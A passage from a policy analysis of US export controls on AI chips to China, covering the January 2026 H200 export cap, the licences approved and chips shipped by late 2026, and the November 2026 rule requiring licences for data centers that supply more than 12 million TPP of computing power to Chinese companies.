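| CNAS, H200 and MI325X | 890,000 H200-equivalents | 14.1 billion | 18 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, H200 only | 1 million chips | 15.8 billion | 20 |
| CNAS, all eligible chips | 2.3 million H200-equivalents | 36.4 billion | 46 |

Allowing for US sales higher than recorded, IFP estimated that the cap would likely permit at most about a million chips. Even under the lowest estimate, China could receive 17 times as much TPP as the AI Diffusion Rule would have let India's unvetted buyers license over three years.

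*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, predicted that the cap would at first rise by 150,000 chips a quarter, which would require American customers to buy 300,000 more every quarter. But according to IFP, worldwide sales of H100s and H200s together had fallen to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, so growth on that scale was very unlikely. CNAS and IFP expected the cap to stay about the same.

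CNAS estimated that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, so the cap of 890,000 would allow more than twice that amount. But China's output is uncertain. The IAPS memo gives a range of 227,400 to 606,400 Hopper-equivalents a year (Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100 and H200), so 890,000 H200s would equal between a year and a half and almost four years of Chinese production. CNAS also said the cap nearly equaled OpenAI's entire computing power at the end of 2025, but it is only about half of Epoch's estimate of that computing power, 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

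A sum of TPP understates what China would gain for inference, because much of the H200's appeal is its memory, which TPP does not measure. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s.

### Too generous, or too hard to check

The cap is so large mainly because BIS counts all US shipments since each chip's launch. The count includes the 2024 boom, when Nvidia sold as many as 791,000 H100s and H200s in a quarter. China could therefore buy at once half of what American customers had accumulated in almost two years. If BIS had counted only the last quarter of 2025, the limit would be about 8,600 chips for the two models combined, based on IFP's assumption about the US share.

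Critics also doubted that BIS could verify what exporters told it. The Council on Foreign Relations thought the Commerce Department would struggle to prove that any certification was knowingly false, and CNAS called the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". These objections apply most strongly to the promises about who will use the chips in China. The 50 percent condition is easier to check, because BIS can demand invoices and shipping records. However, its requirement that the American chips be for use in the United States is harder to enforce, since a buyer can later move them.

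A separate condition could have limited exports more tightly than the cap. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock, about 700,000 H200s in late 2025, would do this. But it judged that making new H200s almost certainly would, because the factories and memory suppliers were sold out. An H200 uses six stacks of memory and a B200 uses eight of the same kind, so each new H200 could leave American customers with three-quarters of a B200 less, a loss of 1.7 times the H200's own TPP. If BIS had enforced this condition strictly, exports would have ended with the existing stock, below every estimate of the cap.

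In a statement quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler defended the policy, saying that export controls should evolve with technology and that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". CNAS opposes the sales but gives a better argument for them, which is that the American lead will widen if US computing power keeps tripling every year while exports to China stay fixed. This addresses the concern about who is ahead, but not the concern about what China's military could do with 890,000 H200s, which doesn't depend on how many chips Americans have.

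### Licenses and deliveries by late 2026

On November 19, 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS's licensing data. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, dates the approvals to between December 2025 and May 2026.

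If all of these were H200s, their total would be 13.9 billion TPP, very close to CNAS's estimate of the cap. BIS may have approved sales up to the limit, but the match could be chance, and outsiders can't check this without the US sales figures. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, which raises doubts about how carefully they examined the certifications.

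The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. Tencent's approvals were for twice the limit of 75,000 H200s per Chinese company that the administration had considered in March, according to The Daily Perspective's *Washington Weighs 75,000-Chip Cap as H200 Saga Twists Again* (2026).

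Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centers. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "very few" shipments. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026), but most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside mainland China. By then the obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to rely less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) put the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000, while several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

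BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so the chips stored there probably count as exported. If so, they had used 9.5 billion TPP of the cap.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). IFP reports a price of $27,000 per chip for Chinese orders. At that price, the sales would amount to about 89,000 H200s, so Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong stock as sold. On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She did not explain why or say whether shipments would resume.

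## The November 2026 limit on computing power supplied to Chinese companies

The January 2026 cap applies to chips shipped to China, but Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries, including types too powerful to qualify for the easier review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls. BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore buy controlled chips and rent them to a Chinese company that would have needed a license to own them in Malaysia.

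On November 19, 2026, BIS restricted such rentals through a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. A supplier now needs a license to send controlled chips to a data center in any foreign country if it knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in an arms-embargoed destination or Macau. The restriction depends on where the customers or their parents are based, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

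### How the license requirement works

In § 744.24, BIS controls chips, over which it already had authority, based on what their owner will do with them. It did not make renting out computing power an export in itself, and its authority to do so is uncertain. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), many people see a gap in BIS's powers over cloud services. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to fill that gap.

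The requirement also applies when a data center's customers change after it buys the chips. If an Arvenian data center buys chips for local customers and takes on a large Chinese customer a year later, BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips within Arvenia. The owner or operator then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server. The control also covers somewhat weaker chips than the 2025 quotas did, because it applies to all of 3A090 except the part on memory.

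The requirement apparently doesn't apply to a data center in Virginia that rents H100s to a Chinese company, because the chips stay in the United States and so aren't exported. The House bill would cover at least some access of that kind.

Exceeding 12 million TPP triggers a license requirement, but BIS reviews applications case by case and can approve more, whereas it would have refused licenses above a country allocation. As BIS describes the requirement, it applies to chips destined for a data center that serves Chinese companies above the threshold, whichever customers the chips are for. For example, if a data center has 50,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to a Chinese company, its suppliers would need a license for every further controlled chip they send, including those meant for a local hospital.

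### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s, or about 1.5 percent of a country allocation. It is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that one owner could have bought in a year under the LPP exception. The table shows how much hardware of each type a data center could provide to Chinese companies without exceeding the threshold.

| Chip | Chips within 12 million TPP | Complete servers or racks |
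|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2,403 | 300 eight-chip servers |
| Nvidia H100 | 758 | 94 eight-chip servers |
| Nvidia B200 | 333 | 41 eight-chip servers |
| Nvidia B300 | 222 | 27 eight-chip servers |
| Nvidia GB300 | 200 | 2 racks of 72 chips |
| Nvidia Rubin, rated at its training speed | 85 | 1 rack of 72 chips |
| Nvidia Rubin, rated at its inference speed | 60 | None |

A single rack of Rubins has 10.1 million TPP at the chip's advertised training speed and 14.4 million at its inference speed. The speed BIS accepts for the rating therefore determines whether a data center needs a license to rent one rack to a Chinese company. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the same uncertainty would instead have changed a country's allocation by about 30 percent.

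The limit equals exactly 200 GB300 chips, a thousandth of the highest step in the abandoned draft of early 2026, which was 200,000 GB300s. Officials may have started from a round number of GB300s, as they seem to have done with H100s in 2025. The evidence is much weaker this time, because the limit is also a round number in TPP, 12 million.

On the earlier assumptions of 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization, a full country allocation would have reached 10^26 operations in 59 days. The threshold is about a 66th of that allocation, or 758 H100s, which would need about 10.6 years. With 8-bit training, they would need 5.3 years at best. GB300s at the threshold would need almost 16 years at 16 bits, because much of their rating comes from 4-bit speed. Even repeating GPT-4's training would take 758 H100s more than two years. A Chinese developer that stays below the threshold at one data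 center therefore can't train anything close to a frontier model there.

BIS also wants to keep companies from running advanced models, but the threshold is less strict for that purpose. The 757 H200s that fit under the threshold could in theory serve about six million users a month, at the ratio IAPS calculated for DeepSeek.

### One site or several

The total covers a single data center or a group of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An ordinary internet connection presumably isn't enough to link them, since every data center has one. But large cloud companies often move work and data among their sites automatically, so BIS could treat dozens of sites as one.

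This would be much harder on a large cloud company than on small ones. A company with fifty linked sites has one threshold of 12 million TPP for all of them, while fifty independent operators have one each, or 600 million TPP in total. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

Under the same rule, a Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers and have 119 million TPP in total without any data center exceeding the threshold. If those chips could work as one cluster, they would reach 10^26 operations in about 13 months. Slow connections between the sites would make pretraining impractical, but the company could still use the chips for much of its reinforcement learning. If it linked the rented chips with its own software, it might turn the separate data centers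 into linked ones, though the operators might not know.

### Which customers, and which chips

It is unclear whether the 12 million TPP limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. In its preamble, BIS refers in one place to computing power provided "to or for an entity" from the countries concerned, and elsewhere to "companies". The law firms differ in the same way, with Wiley referring to an entity and Morrison Foerster to companies.

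The limit could apply to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them together. BIS is worried about a company that trains advanced models, and ten unrelated Chinese online shops with 100 H100s each are not equivalent to such a company. But a limit for each customer would be easy to avoid, because a developer could rent through several companies that seem unrelated. Morrison Foerster's advice to separate Chinese customers from others also makes more sense if the Chinese customers count as a group. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator would add up the computing power it supplies to all its Chinese customers.

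It is also uncertain whether to count the chips installed, reserved or used. TPP is a speed, so a sum of TPP describes capacity at a given moment. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for one day a month has 15.8 million TPP on that day but averages about 0.5 million over the month. BIS refers to "access" to computing power, which fits reserved capacity best because a customer has access to reserved chips even when they are idle. For customers who draw on a shared pool without reserving chips, "access" could mean the most computing power their accounts allow them to use at once.

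Suppose an Arvenian data center has 4,000 H100s. One Chinese customer reserves 600 and uses 450 on average, while another reserves 400 and uses 250.

| Chips counted | First customer (TPP) | Second customer (TPP) | Both together (TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average use | 7.1 million | 4.0 million | 11.1 million |
| Reserved | 9.5 million | 6.3 million | 15.8 million |
| All chips installed | 63.3 million | 63.3 million | 63.3 million |

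If BIS counts reserved chips, the data center is below the threshold for each customer but above it for the two together. If it counts average use, the data center is below the threshold in both cases. BIS probably doesn't intend to count everything installed, because a Chinese customer with a single server would then put a large data center over the threshold, making it pointless for data centers of that size. The installed total might still matter where customers share the whole cluster, which is another reason to keep customers separate. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and how BIS adds up computing power key issues for the public comments.

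### Services already running and recommender systems

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license. If they keep providing that service without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS probably threatened their future supplies because an operator that only continues an existing service doesn't export or transfer anything.

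Morrison Foerster says BIS also made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier deployments of this kind were legal. Operators who relied on BIS's published position on cloud services could therefore face questions about their past business as well as their current contracts. BIS allowed chips already on the way when the rule took effect to be delivered until December 21, under certain conditions.

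BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. It wrote that these "do not pose the same national security threat". According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the customer must use the computing power only for this purpose, and reporting requirements apply.

The exception could let a Chinese shopping company rent 10,000 H100s, 13 times the threshold, if it used them only for recommendations. But the same chips can train a language model, so an operator trying to comply would have to find out what its customer runs on them. The 2025 quotas, by contrast, counted a chip the same way whatever its owner did with it.

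### Counting by user instead of owner

Under the 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security added up chips by owner and location. Suppose two Arvenian companies each bought 1,600 H100s, or 25.3 million TPP, under the LPP exception. One rents its chips to local hospitals, and the other rents them to a Chinese AI developer. Both companies would have had the same total under the 2025 rule, and neither would have needed an ordinary license. Under § 744.24, the first company's supplier doesn't need a license for this use, but the second company's supplier does, because the developer receives more than twice the threshold.

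A data center with 100,000 H100s that serves only Arvenian companies is also outside § 744.24, although its computing power is twice Arvenia's old allocation. The new approach avoids most of the complaints about the country quotas. It doesn't rank Poland below Germany or give India the same limit as Malta, and a country can buy as much computing power as it likes for its own companies, unless another license requirement applies.

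The 2025 rule put some conditions on rentals, separate from its quotas. In § 744.24, the TPP total itself depends on who uses the chips.

Shortly before, Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). If the quota refers to computing power, a partner with 10,000 GB300s could have rented up to 4,900 to Chinese companies, or 294 million TPP, which is more than 24 times the amount that now requires a license. A fixed threshold suits BIS's purpose better, because the computing power allowed under a percentage quota grows with the data center, while 4,900 chips give a Chinese developer the same training capacity wherever they are.

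### Licenses for five countries

The same regulation, which also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, requires a license for controlled chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or moving between companies within those countries. This requirement has no TPP threshold, so a Malaysian university apparently needs a license to buy even one eight-chip H100 server. Under the LPP exception, it could have bought 212 such servers a year without a license.

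The danger here is that someone will ship the chips on to China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis says its data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to the news summary *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s. Even if the true figure is half that, a limit on rentals alone would not affect a major source of computing power.

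The exemption for American companies, which according to Stan requires monthly reports, does not apply to § 744.24. A supplier to an American cloud company therefore still needs a license to send chips to Malaysia if the supplier knows that the data center there will provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. A government now has to judge whether Washington considers its enforcement good enough, whereas under the 2025 quotas it could work out its position from a published total.

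### Reactions

Johnson reports that BIS issued the 132-page regulation without taking comments first, citing its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council played an unusual role in writing it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This may matter because BIS staff will have to answer questions about counting and decide license applications.

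China's government objected the day after BIS released the text. Its Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, according to EconoTimes.

The rule seems to have affected business quickly. AIAIAI.FYI reports that by early December, SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of the delayed business may resume if BIS grants licenses, so the total isn't yet a measure of lost sales.

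At the rental prices that IFP collected in late 2025, a customer using H200s up to the threshold would pay about $19 million a year. Reaching $12.58 billion in a year would take more than 600 such customers. Most of the affected business therefore probably comes from contracts far above 12 million TPP, for which the unclear counting rules make no difference. Those rules matter more to an operator with a few medium-sized Chinese customers.

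SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may shift their training to China and run their finished models abroad. That would fit the design of the threshold, because separate copies of a finished model can run at many small sites, each below 12 million TPP.

### Checking who uses the chips

An inspector could check a 2025 quota by counting servers. Under § 744.24, a count shows only how much computing power a data center has, and BIS must also find out who rents it. An operator can calculate how much computing power it supplies to each Chinese customer by using its contracts and usage records to find the number of chips available to that customer, then multiplying by each chip's TPP. Outsiders can't see those records, so BIS depends on operators to keep them honestly and hand them over.

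BIS requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including direct and indirect ownership. Its January 2026 regulation on sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) similarly required buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. In both cases, the companies doing the checks also earn money from the customers they are supposed to turn away.

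The customer's identity is the hardest part to verify. Shell companies could rent chips to evade § 744.24, much as they could have bought chips under the 2025 small-order exception. Renting may be easier to hide than buying, because the chips never move and the customer can stop using them at any time. A Chinese developer could also rent from a data center through a Singaporean reseller. BIS covers "indirect" access for this reason, but an operator would need the names of the reseller's customers to comply.

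The size of the payments would help an operator that wanted to check its customers. A new company with no known products and a computing bill of $19 million a year is an obvious warning sign. The signs would be much less obvious if the developer used twenty shell companies at twenty data centers, each spending under a million dollars a year. But the developer would then get only about as much computing power as one data center could have provided without a license.

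A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the planned use. The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability of that use, so a supplier can't safely ignore warning signs. But BIS would still have to prove what Nvidia or a server maker knew when it shipped the chips. The duty on data center operators is more useful, because they deal with customers directly and can see when a small customer becomes a large one.

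BIS can put the most pressure on a foreign operator by threatening to cut off its supply of new chips. An operator that plans to expand, or to replace its H100s with Rubins, has a lot to lose from an export ban. The threat matters less to a company that has already bought all the chips it wants and expects to earn back their cost within a few years.
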